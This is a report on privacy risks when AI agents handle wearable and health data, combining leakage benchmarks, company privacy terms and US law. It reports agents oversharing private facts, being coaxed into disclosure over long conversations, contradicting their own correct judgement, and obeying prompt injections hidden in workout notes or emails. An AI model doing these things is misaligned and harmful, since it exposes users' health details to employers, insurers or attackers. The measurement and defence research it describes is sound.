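Drinking seems hard to detect from wearable data. *Passive data do not improve prediction or detection of alcohol consumption* (Langener, Haddox and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave people with depression a Garmin watch for 90 days and combined its readings with phone data, including visits to bars and liquor stores. For the 153 people who drank on some days but not others, the model had an AUC of 0.67, about the same as a model that used only the day of the week.

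An earlier study reported 95% accuracy in predicting binge drinking. Langener and colleagues point out that it trained and tested its model on data from the same people at different times, so the model may have learned who drank a lot rather than when they were drinking. This is a flaw if the aim is to predict a stranger's behaviour. The flaw offers less reassurance to someone who logs their drinks in the same app as their heart rate, because a company holding both records could train a model on that person's own history.

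### Documented uses and feared ones

*The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* contains Fitbit data from 59,018 people, which researchers can study alongside health records, genetic data and surveys. Oura sent records from its own cloud to university researchers for *Biometrics of complete human pregnancy recorded by wearable devices* (2024). Regulators have taken action over the period-tracking app Flo Health sharing users' data with outside companies.

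Insurers and employers receive wearable data, at least where people agree to share it. The US life insurer John Hancock has offered discounts since 2015 to customers who share data from activity trackers. Na and colleagues wrote in 2018 that device makers were sharing de-identified activity data with employers, advertisers and health care organisations. Their example of an employer re-identifying staff is hypothetical, however. Surma and colleagues list unfair credit scores and insurance prices as possible consequences of linking step counts to people, but they don't document an example.

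Police and courts have used wearable data in criminal cases. In Connecticut, prosecutors relied on Connie Dabate's Fitbit record at the trial of her husband, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of murdering her. The record showed her moving around after the time when he said an intruder had killed her. The prosecutors needed only a time-stamped step count and the name of the person wearing the device, not machine learning. An AI company's log of an agent's tool calls could contain the same kind of record, and investigators might one day ask for it.

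## How often do AI agents disclose personal data they were given?

Researchers measure leakage with invented scenarios, much like the example of the agent that mentioned its user's climbing heart rate to a running club. They give an agent a role, some private data and a task that ends in a message or another action. A person or a second model then checks whether the result contains any private data the task did not require.

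Most of these tests take their rule for what counts as out of place from contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises the theory, sharing information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of the social setting the information came from. Researchers describe each flow of information by five things: who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of data it is and on what terms it is shared.

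Changing one of the five can change whether a disclosure is appropriate. A runner's resting heart rate is appropriate in a message to her coach, who uses it to plan her training, but not in a message to her landlord. This approach suits wearable data better than a list of secrets would, because hardly anything in a sleep record is secret from everyone. But someone has to decide what the norms are, and people disagree, so test designers usually drop the cases their judges dispute.

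### PrivacyLens

Several later tests build on *PrivacyLens*, for which Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 493 situations in which sharing a piece of information would break a norm. They drew on US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers, and kept only situations that at least two of three annotators considered sensitive. GPT-4 expanded each one into a short story and then simulated the user's email, calendar and notes. In one case, John asks an agent to email his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. The model under test receives everything the agent has read so far and writes only the final message.

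The test covered nine models. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked in 26% of cases and Meta's Llama-3-70B in 39%. These figures count only messages that helped the user, since a model that writes nothing useful has little chance to leak. Without the instruction, the rates were 27% and 38%, so the instruction made almost no difference.

The models usually answered correctly when Shao and colleagues asked them directly whether an agent should share the information. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time. Claude 3 Sonnet was right every time but still leaked information in 38% of cases. The smaller Llama-3-8B had the lowest leak rate, but some of its messages sent the recipient to the user's Notion page. The study did not count these messages as leaks, though they offer the recipient far more information than one careless sentence would.

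Every case contained something the agent should have withheld, and the instructions were deliberately vague, so the 26% rate does not mean that agents leak something in a quarter of ordinary emails.

### When the agent fetches the data itself

PrivacyLens gives the model a finished set of search results. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turned 150 PrivacyLens cases into a live test, PrivacyLens-Live, in which the agent searches Gmail and Notion through MCP tools. OpenAI's o3 leaked information in 17.4% of cases when it was given the search results and in 26.3% when it had to do the searching. In a third version, another person's agent asked the user's agent for the information, and o3 leaked it in 24.3% of cases.

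Part of the increase came from unreliable searching. Some searches failed or repeated earlier ones, and the agent sometimes found a confidential document but not the public one it needed, so it used the confidential one. It leaked less when Wang and colleagues gave it a tool that fetched all the messages at once.

This complicates the advice to give an agent as little data as possible, because an agent that has only the wrong document may do worse than one that has both the right and wrong documents. When a user asks about last night's sleep, the safest result is that night's sleep data and nothing else, which requires a connector that can find it reliably.

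### More data and more use

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office work in 125 cases where a single search returned both facts the recipient needed and facts the agent should have withheld. Across nine models, the share of cases with at least one leak ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate partly because it shared too little, passing on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed.

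Fu and colleagues then varied the amount of data given to GPT-5, from one needed and one sensitive entry up to 12 of each. As the number of entries grew, the share of cases with a leak rose steadily, while the share of sensitive entries that leaked fell. Both can happen because more entries give the agent more chances to leak one. For example, a hypothetical agent with one sensitive entry might leak it in 10% of cases. If it had 12 sensitive entries and leaked each one only 3% of the time, independently of the others, it would leak at least one in 31% of cases.

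The rising figure matters more for someone whose connector returns six weeks of records, because one leaked fact can do harm. GPT-5 also leaked more often when the user asked it to be thorough, and almost twice as often when the user pointed it to particular sources as well.

Many assistants also remember facts from earlier chats. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reveal such facts where they don't belong, using ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts and 46 writing tasks. It measured the share of a person's facts that a model revealed inappropriately at least once. For GPT-5, this was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. It rose to 25.1% when GPT-5 did every task five times, because it revealed different facts on different tries. With five tries per task, other models ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

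Some of the leaked facts look a lot like wearable data. In a letter applying for a personal loan, a model told the bank that the user's weight had dropped from 102 to 85 kilograms, the kind of data a connected scale records. In another letter, a model told a university's financial aid office about a higher dose of blood pressure medication.

The models often chose the right subject but disclosed too much about it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, and over five tries also gave it 14% of the financial facts it had no reason to see. If the same thing happens with wearable data, an agent writing to a coach might appropriately mention training but also reveal that the user barely slept on the night of a particular party.

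*HEAMS* (2026) comes close to directly testing whether giving a model personal data leads it to leak that data. Over 729 tasks, a model with no memory of the user leaked 1.2% of the details it should have withheld, compared with 50.8% when everything it remembered was in its context. The comparison also shows why people accept this leakage, since the model passed on 97% of the details it was supposed to share when it had them all, and only 26% without memory.

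### Current models

The most recent large test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers models released between February and September 2026. It ran 12 agents five times on each of 936 tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. Each agent combined a model with a framework, the software that runs the model step by step and gives it tools. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have had it.

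| Model | Framework | Tasks leaked in the first run | Tasks leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
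| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are far higher than anyone should expect in daily use, because Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing, for example by asking for a complete and precise account. They also kept only the tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked personal data. In one task, a recruiter's agent running GPT-6 Astra had to send a hiring manager an update on the candidates, using the wording of its sources. It included one candidate's misdemeanour from 2017.

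Claude Opus 5's 32.5% does not show that it is more careless than GPT-4 was in 2024, because the tasks are different and much harder. Comparing agents that did the same tasks is more informative, and the gaps between them are large. All 12 agents completed between 94% and 99% of the tasks, so the ones that leaked less did not do so by doing less work.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data at least once in five runs on 46.0% of the tasks. If it had the same 32.5% chance of leaking on every task and every run, that figure would have been 86%, so it leaked repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. One run without a leak does not guarantee that later runs will be free of leaks. Of the tasks where the agent did not leak data in the first run, it leaked data in a later run on about one in five.

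It isn't clear that more capable models leak less. When Wang and colleagues ran the original PrivacyLens cases on newer models, the leak rate was 39.8% for the small Qwen3-8B and 27.2% for OpenAI's o1. But when Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions leaked more, while also passing on more of what the recipient needed. Fu's team suggests that small models sometimes miss sensitive details in long documents and so can't repeat them. The differences in the table probably depend more on how each company trains its models than on how capable the models are.

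Agents that operate a screen, clicking through apps as a person would, have the same problem. UKPLab's *Contextual integrity for computer-use agents* describes AgentCIBench, a test with six apps, including a messenger, a calendar and a map. The test divides the leakage rate by the share of tasks the agent did not refuse, so that an agent can't look careful by refusing everything. An agent that refuses 40% of tasks and leaks in 30% of all tasks scores 50%. Crosley's *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* reports that 11 of the 15 agents tested leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and that the average was 67.9%.

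### When someone is after the data

Unlike the tests so far, *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), also known as *Beyond Jailbreaking*, includes a questioner who is trying to get the information, played by another model. In one scenario, an agent working for a hospital answers an insurer's questions about a claim. The agent has the patient's records, and each item is labeled to show whether the agent may share it. The questioner behaves like an ordinary insurance employee but is trying to get one forbidden item, and can continue the conversation for up to 100 exchanges.

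When Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B ran both the questioner and the agent, the questioner got the patient's family medical history in 15 of 20 conversations (75%). An older method that asks isolated questions succeeded in 15%. A different version of the questioner succeeded in 65% of conversations, and in 90% when it ran on a larger model. When the agent talked to an honest insurer, the conversation took two to five exchanges and the agent leaked nothing.

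The agent also revealed information indirectly. In one conversation it mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly concluded that the patient had depression. Similarly, an agent with wearable data could refuse to say whether its user is pregnant but still share temperature readings that suggest it.

The study covered only 20 people per scenario and one fairly small model as the agent, and it tested no defence. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 may well go longer before disclosing data. The study does show that the length of a conversation matters. With one version of the questioner, the risk in each exchange was highest after about 10 to 20 exchanges, which a test that stops after one question would miss.

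Agents can also disclose personal data when the other party isn't hostile. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents in a group became more likely to disclose sensitive facts after seeing other agents disclose theirs. A person's health agent may one day join a group chat with other people's agents to plan a race, and if a few of those agents shared health data, the others could become more likely to share it too.

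### Prompt injection

An attacker can use prompt injection to give an agent instructions without talking to it, by hiding them in data the agent will read. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user. For example, an agent summarising a month of training reads each workout's title and notes along with the distances and heart rates. An instruction in one of the notes enters the context as text, just as the user's question did. The model has to distinguish requests from data, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

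Some wearable data is safer than the rest because it can't hold written instructions from an attacker. Oura's sleep stages, for example, are strings of digits, but workout titles, notes, comments and other people's training plans can contain sentences. Most people write their own workout titles, so an attacker would more likely use text from outside, such as a shared plan or an email that the same agent reads. The attacker also needs a way to get the data out, such as a tool that sends messages. A connector that only reads sleep records doesn't let an agent send them to a stranger, but another connector in the same chat might.

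Kodathala and colleagues point out that injected instructions can extract anything in the model's context. If the context holds one night of data, an attacker can take only that night's data at that moment, unless the agent also has a tool that can fetch more. In that case, the attacker could take anything the tool can reach.

*VPI-Bench* tests variants of this attack on agents that work by looking at a screen. Its 306 test cases cover five widely used platforms and place the instructions in what the agent sees. It is designed to follow an attack from the hidden instruction to the resulting harm, which may be a leak or an unauthorised action. PrivacyLens, CI-Work and AgentCIScope do not include attackers, so their reported rates leave out this added risk for agents that read text from strangers.

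### What reduces leakage

Telling a model to be careful helps a little. Fu and colleagues tried two such prompts on GPT-5, and both reduced leakage but also made the model leave out things the recipient needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it shared less of everything.

Wang and colleagues' method, PrivacyChecker, worked much better. It is also a prompt, but it makes the model check each flow of information before writing. The model lists every flow the task involves, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms. It then decides whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason and leaves out any information it judges inappropriate to share.

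| Measure | Tested on | Leakage, before and after | Usefulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to withhold sensitive information | GPT-5, by Fu and colleagues | 27.8% to 21.3% of cases | 93% to 81% of needed facts passed on |
| Telling the model to consider sender and recipient | GPT-5, by Fu and colleagues | 27.8% to 22.1% of cases | 93% to 85% of needed facts passed on |
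| PrivacyChecker | GPT-4o, by Wang and colleagues | 33.1% to 8.3% of cases | 2.69 to 2.45 on a helpfulness scale of 0 to 3 |
| Recalling a memory only when the task needs it | A memory system called MilaMem, in *HEAMS* | 35.3% to 16.7% of withheld details | 63% to 57% of allowed details passed on |

Leakage rose when Wang and colleagues let the model judge each flow without writing down its decisions. With GPT-4o it went from 8.3% to 11.4%, and with the smaller Qwen3-14B it almost doubled, from 15.9% to 30.6%. This fits their observation that models without PrivacyChecker seldom considered privacy in their reasoning and went straight to finishing the task.

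In the live test, PrivacyChecker cut o3's leakage from 26.3% to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where the check was placed. One place that worked was the description of the Gmail tool, so a connector's author could add such a check without the AI company's help. PrivacyChecker was less effective in 36 new, more complicated cases, which involved three tools instead of two and another agent making the request. In those cases, leakage fell only from 28.6% to 16.7%.

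Wang and colleagues also reviewed the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used PrivacyChecker. In 18, the model wrongly judged that sharing the information was acceptable. In another 11, it correctly judged that the information should not be shared, then shared it anyway. Better instructions might fix some of the wrong judgements, but they can't do much about cases where the model's output contradicts its correct judgement.

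*It Takes Two* (2026) describes another possibility, training a model to decide by context what to share. Before the training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, revealed about 26% of a person's facts in the wrong context after 48 tasks on the CIMemories test. After the training, it revealed fewer than 5%. Ordinary users can't train Claude or ChatGPT this way, so it depends on the AI companies.

### How far this applies to wearable data

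Few of these tests include data a watch would record. The exception is the test by Kodathala and colleagues on synthetic wearable records, in which agents with the whole record in their context leaked data in 55% of the privacy runs. AgentCIScope's health category covers diagnoses, medical conditions, prescriptions and treatment history, but not sleep or heart rate.

That omission could matter, because agents treat different kinds of data very differently. Averaged over the 12 agents, Guo and colleagues found leakage rates of 17.1% for credit card details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Agents also protected medical records better than general personal information. They read this as caution about data that people conventionally recognise as sensitive. An agent may therefore protect a diagnosis of sleep apnoea but disclose a remark like "slept badly all week", which sounds like small talk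 but could reveal just as much to an employer.

The scenarios are also invented, and the scoring isn't perfect. A person who checked 157 of the facts that AgentCIScope marks as protected agreed with 94% of the markings. In one disagreement, the checker thought that telling hotel staff about a guest's preferences might just get the guest better service. Models do most of the scoring, and in a check of 50 tasks, the model and the person agreed 92% of the time on whether anything had leaked. Errors of this size matter little next to a gap between 33% and 94%, but they could easily explain a difference of a few points.

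Most conversations about wearable data also have no outside recipient. If someone asks how they slept in a chat with no email or messaging tool, the agent can't leak their data in the way these tests measure, although the AI company still receives it. The rates become relevant when the agent can also write to other people.

With memory turned on, an assistant may still have details from a question about sleep when it writes to someone else weeks later. The closest evidence from a product in public use comes from *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants. It tested whether Google's Gemini would include remembered facts about the user in emails when those facts had not come up in the conversation. Gemini disclosed 59 of the facts at least once, or 71% of those tested, and the overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The facts included severe anaemia, emergency surgery after a miscarriage,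 and heavy drinking with blackouts. Gemini disclosed only about 10% of identifiers. The emails were part of a proof of concept, so they show that a commercial assistant can disclose remembered facts, but not how often this happens to real users.

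## What do companies' own AI health features promise, and what do they leave out?

Someone who wants an agent to read their sleep data can use a big company's AI health feature instead of typing a Garmin password into a hobbyist's server. Five big companies launched such features within ten weeks at the start of 2026, with stricter privacy terms than those for their ordinary chats. OpenAI later loosened its terms. Since November, it has been able to train its models on a conversation about a user's heart rate unless the user has turned training off.

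### Five launches

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on 7 January, and Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, according to Christakis's *The health AI agent rush*. Amazon opened Health AI on 22 January to members of One Medical, its chain of clinics, and expanded it in March. Microsoft launched Copilot Health on 12 March, and the AI search company Perplexity launched Perplexity Health a week later.

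Théodore Christakis, who holds a chair in AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, compared the five products on 16 points soon after the last launch. All five connect to medical records and to wearables or fitness apps, such as Apple Health, Fitbit and Oura. All five companies promised to store health conversations separately from other chats and not to train on health data. Anthropic and Perplexity limited their features to paying customers. Christakis describes all five as available only in the United States. OpenAI's first test group was open to people in other countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where stricter rules apply.

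### How ChatGPT's terms changed

In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space with its own chats, files and memories. ChatGPT could use facts from a user's other chats there, such as a recent house move, but health information would "never flow back" to those chats. If someone brought up their health in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving the conversation into Health for the extra protection.

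OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the Health space. When OpenAI opened the feature to all US adults on 23 July, it therefore let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation. For example, ChatGPT could take a user's food allergy into account when asked for a restaurant. People from the test group kept their old health chats in a separate project that still has the original limits.

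| | January | 23 July | 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A test group | US adults, on iPhone and the web | US adults, on Android and desktop too |
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | Only in the Health space | In any chat | In any chat, and in "dots", OpenAI's proactive assistants |
| Can OpenAI train on chats that use the data? | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Yes, unless the user turns training off |
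| Can OpenAI target ads using those chats? | No | No | No promise for chats, only for synced data |

OpenAI also changed the permission settings. In July, ChatGPT asked before using connected health data unless the user chose to always allow it. In September, OpenAI made "Allow low-risk actions" the default for new connections. This setting presumably lets ChatGPT read health data without asking, because the menu has a more restrictive option called "Allow read actions." Users can restore the prompts by choosing "Always ask."

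ChatGPT can also send an update when it detects a new trend in someone's Apple Health data. This could help someone whose resting heart rate has been rising for a month, but it means OpenAI's systems examine the data even when the user hasn't asked anything.

### What "no training" covers

In July, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on connected health data, or on conversations using it, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT." Its help page still had that promise in the autumn. On 19 November, OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) narrowed the promise to the synced data itself. Depending on the user's settings, OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from it, to improve its models. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that the model-training setting is on by default for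 consumer accounts.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT why they felt so tired on Tuesday. It replies that they slept for four hours and their resting heart rate was nine beats above normal. The user says they were up with chest pain. OpenAI doesn't train on the synced sleep record, but it can train on the reply, which contains the important numbers from that record, and on the remark about chest pain, which the watch didn't record.

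OpenAI's reason is that it wants to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant." OpenAI would probably learn something from real questions about wearable data, and anyone who objects can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the settings. But the promise made to people who connected a watch in August applied whatever their settings were. The notice has no exception for them, and OpenAI says only that it "may" tell users separately about material changes.

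Turning the setting off also doesn't affect data OpenAI has already used. The AI Downside says that in September, users on a technology forum reported finding the switch back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs, and forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but checking the setting takes a few seconds.

Privacy lawyers had predicted something like the November change. Ten months earlier, in January, EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) quoted Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly said that each company sets its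 own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data.

Even the stricter promise covered only "foundation models," the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Christakis points out that a company could keep that promise and still use health data for product analytics, quality improvement or aggregate research. In Google's SensorFM, small add-ons to the large model make the health predictions. A company that trained only such add-ons on its customers' records could truthfully say it hadn't trained a foundation model on them. Nobody has shown that any of the five companies does this.

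Amazon's terms are more open about training. According to Christakis, the company says it trains on "abstracted patterns without directly identifying information." How much that protects people depends on how abstract the patterns are. A pattern such as "people who sleep badly often ask about magnesium" identifies nobody. A record without a name or email address also contains no directly identifying information, but it could still include the person's age, income and three days of step counts. Na and colleagues matched most people in their survey using facts like these.

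Someone who uploads a Garmin export to a chat gets less protection than someone who uses OpenAI's official Health feature. OpenAI's notice defines connected accounts as medical providers, Apple Health, Android's Health Connect and similar sources linked through that feature. An uploaded file is ordinary chat content, and going by the notice's wording, data from an outside connector such as Rod Trent's is too. If the training setting is on, OpenAI can presumably train on both.

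### Advertising, memory, deletion and human review

For the test version, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* ruled out using health conversations, memories or files for ads, and ruled out any ads in the Health space. The July terms ruled out targeting ads with connected data or with conversations that used it. The November notice keeps the ban for synced data but contains no promise about conversations. The omission may be careless drafting rather than a plan to use health conversations for ads. But Christakis notes that OpenAI is building an advertising business with personalisation on by default, so it had a reason to word the notice carefully.

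A company that promises not to target ads can still make money from health questions in other ways. Amazon, for example, directs users of Health AI to One Medical appointments and to prescriptions from Amazon Pharmacy.

The loss of the separate space matters most for memory. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from conversations that use the data, and it can use those memories in later chats on any subject. If a user mentions that they have slept much worse since their divorce, ChatGPT may remember this when it drafts a letter to their landlord. In the tests described in the previous section, models sometimes put remembered details where they didn't belong. OpenAI suggests that people who want to keep health memories separate create a project with its own memory. This restores part of the separation that the January version provided automatically,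 but only for people who know about the option.

OpenAI has a safeguard against the kind of leak those tests measure. Before ChatGPT does something in another connected app that could disclose health data, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, extra checks compare the action with the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. OpenAI tests these checks by having people try to defeat them, but its pages about Health don't give the results. Confirmation is probably more reliable than the checks, since the user can read the message before it goes out.

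Disconnecting a source removes only the synced data, so the user has to delete memories and conversations separately. OpenAI's 30-day deadline starts when the user disconnects the source and doesn't limit how long the company keeps data that nobody deletes. Christakis found that none of the five companies, with the partial exception of Perplexity, published how long it keeps uploaded health data and conversations.

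The promises are weakest on human review. "We don't train on your data" doesn't mean that nobody reads it, though many users probably assume it does. OpenAI's notice allows outside contractors to process health data for customer support, safety monitoring and "improvement services," on OpenAI's instructions. Some human access is hard to avoid, because staff who investigate abuse or repair a failed sync may need to see the data. A company could still publish who can see the data, why, and whether it records each access. Christakis found that the limits on human access were vague or undocumented in four of the five products.

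### What none of the five offers

Christakis judged the products against a standard he had proposed in March, which he calls "sealed mode." It has six parts: no training, no advertising, personalisation that stays within the health space, strict limits on storage time, as little human review as possible, and encryption strong enough to limit even the company's access. None of the five products meets all six.

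All five encrypt health data in storage and in transit over the internet, which protects against someone who steals a disk or intercepts a connection. But the company holds the keys, so, as with Trent's encrypted tokens, anyone with enough access to its systems can still read the data. None offers encryption that would limit the company's own ability to read health conversations.

An AI company could store records under a key that only the user's device holds, and decrypt them briefly inside sealed hardware that its staff can't inspect. It can't copy private messaging apps, where only the two people talking hold the keys, because the model needs readable text to answer a question. This design would be harder to build, and it would also stop the company from training on the conversations or reviewing them for safety.

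None of the companies has submitted to independent verification or published a detailed security design, so users have to take the promises on trust. Christakis also worries that a breach at one of these companies could expose medical records and years of wearable data for people across the country, not just the patients of one hospital.

Christakis describes another gap that affects far more people. OpenAI says that over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and most of them have probably never connected a watch. The new features' protections don't cover those conversations. Christakis argues that companies should have protected them first and added the data connections later. When OpenAI found that most of its testers' health conversations took place outside the protected space, it could have extended the protection to them. In July it did so only for conversations that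 used connected data, and in November it mostly reversed that change.

### The case for connecting medical records

Although combining health records raises privacy concerns, Christakis thinks the medical argument for it is real. According to research he cites on health agents, general advice can harm people if it ignores their medicines, allergies or existing conditions. Beta blockers, for example, slow the heart, so an agent that has only a watch's readings might mistake the drug's effect for improving fitness.

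In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, which Christakis cites, 68% of US physicians were comfortable with patients asking AI about medication and 64% with general health questions. But 49% opposed patients using it to interpret pathology results, and 46% opposed using it to interpret scans.

The safety argument supports giving the agent a list of medicines and diagnoses, which is much less than a complete medical record. ChatGPT users can type in their medicines, conditions and family history even if they have connected only Apple Health. For someone who mainly wants training advice, a few typed lines would provide most of the safety benefit without sharing years of doctors' notes.

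### The companies in between

Connecting medical records usually brings in another company. OpenAI's partner for the January version was b.well, which pulls records from the websites where patients see their results, cleans them up and formats them for AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, but it won't diagnose or treat you* reports that b.well connects data from more than 2.2 million healthcare providers. In that version, disconnecting the records also deleted b.well's copy.

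Other products use the company HealthEx or exchanges run by US states. Christakis also lists Terra, the aggregator that is suing Garmin, among the intermediaries. Each intermediary adds a place where data could leak. ChatGPT gets wearable data from the phone's health store, so a user who connects a watch but no medical records avoids the medical-records intermediary.

b.well's *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* lists what people should understand before they connect anything: what data the app will access, who will see it, how it will be used, for how long, and what control they keep. This is a good test, and the five products fail at least part of it. According to Christakis, users of most of them couldn't find out how long the company would keep their data or which people could read it.

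Device makers also plan to combine wearable data with medical records. Oura announced a plan to bring users' medical records into its app, and the fitness-band maker Whoop announced a similar plan with HealthEx a few weeks later, according to Axios' *The perils of connecting wearables with medical records*. HealthEx's chief executive, Priyanka Agarwal, says that combining the two kinds of data gives people more meaningful health insights.

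HealthEx says the federal record-exchange programme it belongs to requires it to handle data in line with HIPAA. But HIPAA generally stops protecting a record once a patient moves it from a doctor's office into a consumer app. Jodi Daniel, a former federal health technology official, told Axios that the protections are then "based on what the parties agreed to."

Defenders of the plans point to a voluntary code of conduct from the CARIN Alliance, a group of health and technology companies. Its leader, Ryan Howells, called the arrangement "more secure than anything under HIPAA." Daniel responds that such codes mostly cover transparency and consent and don't limit what companies can do with the data. She has the better argument, because a user can consent to almost anything by tapping "agree" at the end of a long document.

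Putting wearable data and medical records under one account also removes a barrier that protected people. Na and colleagues imagined an employer that had to match named activity data to nameless medical records and could get the match wrong. A company that holds a customer's sleep data and diagnoses together doesn't need to match them. It also has the kind of labelled data that Google's researchers needed to train SensorFM's add-ons to predict illnesses. Oura and Whoop may never use the data that way, but their customers would be relying on the companies' terms to prevent it.

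### Court orders and subpoenas

A company's privacy terms can't override a valid legal demand. In its notice, OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data when the law requires it, or when the company believes in good faith that it does. Most companies have a clause like this.

In the United States, lawyers in a lawsuit can often issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, without asking a judge first. The company that receives it can ask a court to narrow or cancel it. A judge can also order a company directly to produce records, and police generally need a search warrant to get the content of someone's messages. In each case, the company finds the records, decrypts them with its own keys and hands them over. If only the user's device held the key, the company could not provide readable records.

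Christakis points to a court order that required OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversation logs in a copyright case, although the people who wrote those conversations had no part in the dispute. Removing names from the logs helps, but a conversation about someone's morning runs may still include the street where they start.

Chat logs can also reveal more than data from a wearable. Prosecutors learned from Connie Dabate's Fitbit only when she had moved. If a father in a custody dispute had asked an agent why his heart rate was so high on Saturday night, the log might contain his heart rate, his bedtime and his explanation that he had been drinking.

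The other parent's lawyer could also demand the conversation from the father, who can read it however well the company encrypts its copy. Routinely deleting old chats would reduce what anyone could obtain, but courts can order companies to keep records they would otherwise delete. Once the father knows about the case, deleting the chat himself could count as destroying evidence.

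## Which United States laws apply once an AI agent holds the data?

HIPAA, the main health privacy law in the United States, depends on who holds the information rather than on what it reveals. A heart rate that a nurse records in a hospital therefore has strong legal protection, while the same reading from a watch usually has much less. Outside HIPAA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a rule for health apps and devices. Its *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) requires companies to tell people when their data is breached but doesn't limit how much they collect, and a few states have stricter laws.

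### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA binds health insurers, health care providers that send bills and similar transactions electronically, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data between formats. It also binds their business associates, which federal regulations define as those who handle protected health information on behalf of one of these organisations, for jobs such as processing claims or analysing data.

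Garmin doesn't fit any of these descriptions when it sells a runner a watch, because it doesn't treat or insure the runner or store the runner's sleep data for a hospital. Rod Trent's hosted connector is outside HIPAA for the same reasons, and so is ChatGPT when someone asks it about last night's sleep.

HIPAA can apply to one of a company's products and not to another. If a hospital hires an AI company to summarise doctors' notes, the AI company is a business associate for that work. The hospital's contract does not protect the same notes when a patient pastes them into the company's consumer app.

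When a patient moves a medical record to a consumer app, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the app's. Suppose a cardiologist diagnoses an irregular heartbeat, and the patient asks the hospital to send the record to an AI health app. HIPAA gives patients a right to a copy, so the hospital sends one. The hospital still can't sell the diagnosis without the patient's written authorisation, but the app's copy is subject only to the app's terms and the laws described below. The hospital generally isn't responsible for what the app does with its copy.

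Hospitals dislike this arrangement too. Mari Savickis, who handles government relations for an association of hospital technology executives, told Axios that "All health data should be afforded the same level of privacy protections," whoever holds it. According to a company that helps digital health firms comply with HIPAA, consumers mistakenly believe that it covers all health data.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

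In 2009 Congress told the FTC to write a breach notification rule for companies that keep health records outside HIPAA. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against the prescription discount service GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million, and the maker of the fertility app Premom, which paid $100,000. In 2024 the FTC amended the rule to make clear that it covers health apps and connected devices.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
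|---|---|---|
| Personal health record | An electronic record of a person's identifiable health information that can technically draw on several sources and exists mainly for that person | A sleep app that can sync with a fitness tracker |
| Vendor | A company that offers or maintains such a record | The maker of the sleep app |
| Related entity | A company that offers services through a vendor's website or app, or that reads health information in such a record or sends it there | The maker of the tracker, when its readings go to the sleep app |
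| Third-party service provider | A company that works for a vendor or related entity and handles the health information as a result | The cloud company that hosts the sleep app |
| Breach of security | Someone obtaining unsecured health information without the person's authorisation | A hacker copying sleep records, or the app giving them to an advertiser against its promises |

Information counts as health information under the rule only if a health care provider, insurer, employer or clearinghouse created or received it. The FTC treats anyone who supplies health care services as a provider, and it defines those services to include any website, app or connected device that tracks vital signs, fitness or sleep. The maker of a sleep tracker is therefore a health care provider under this rule, although not under HIPAA.

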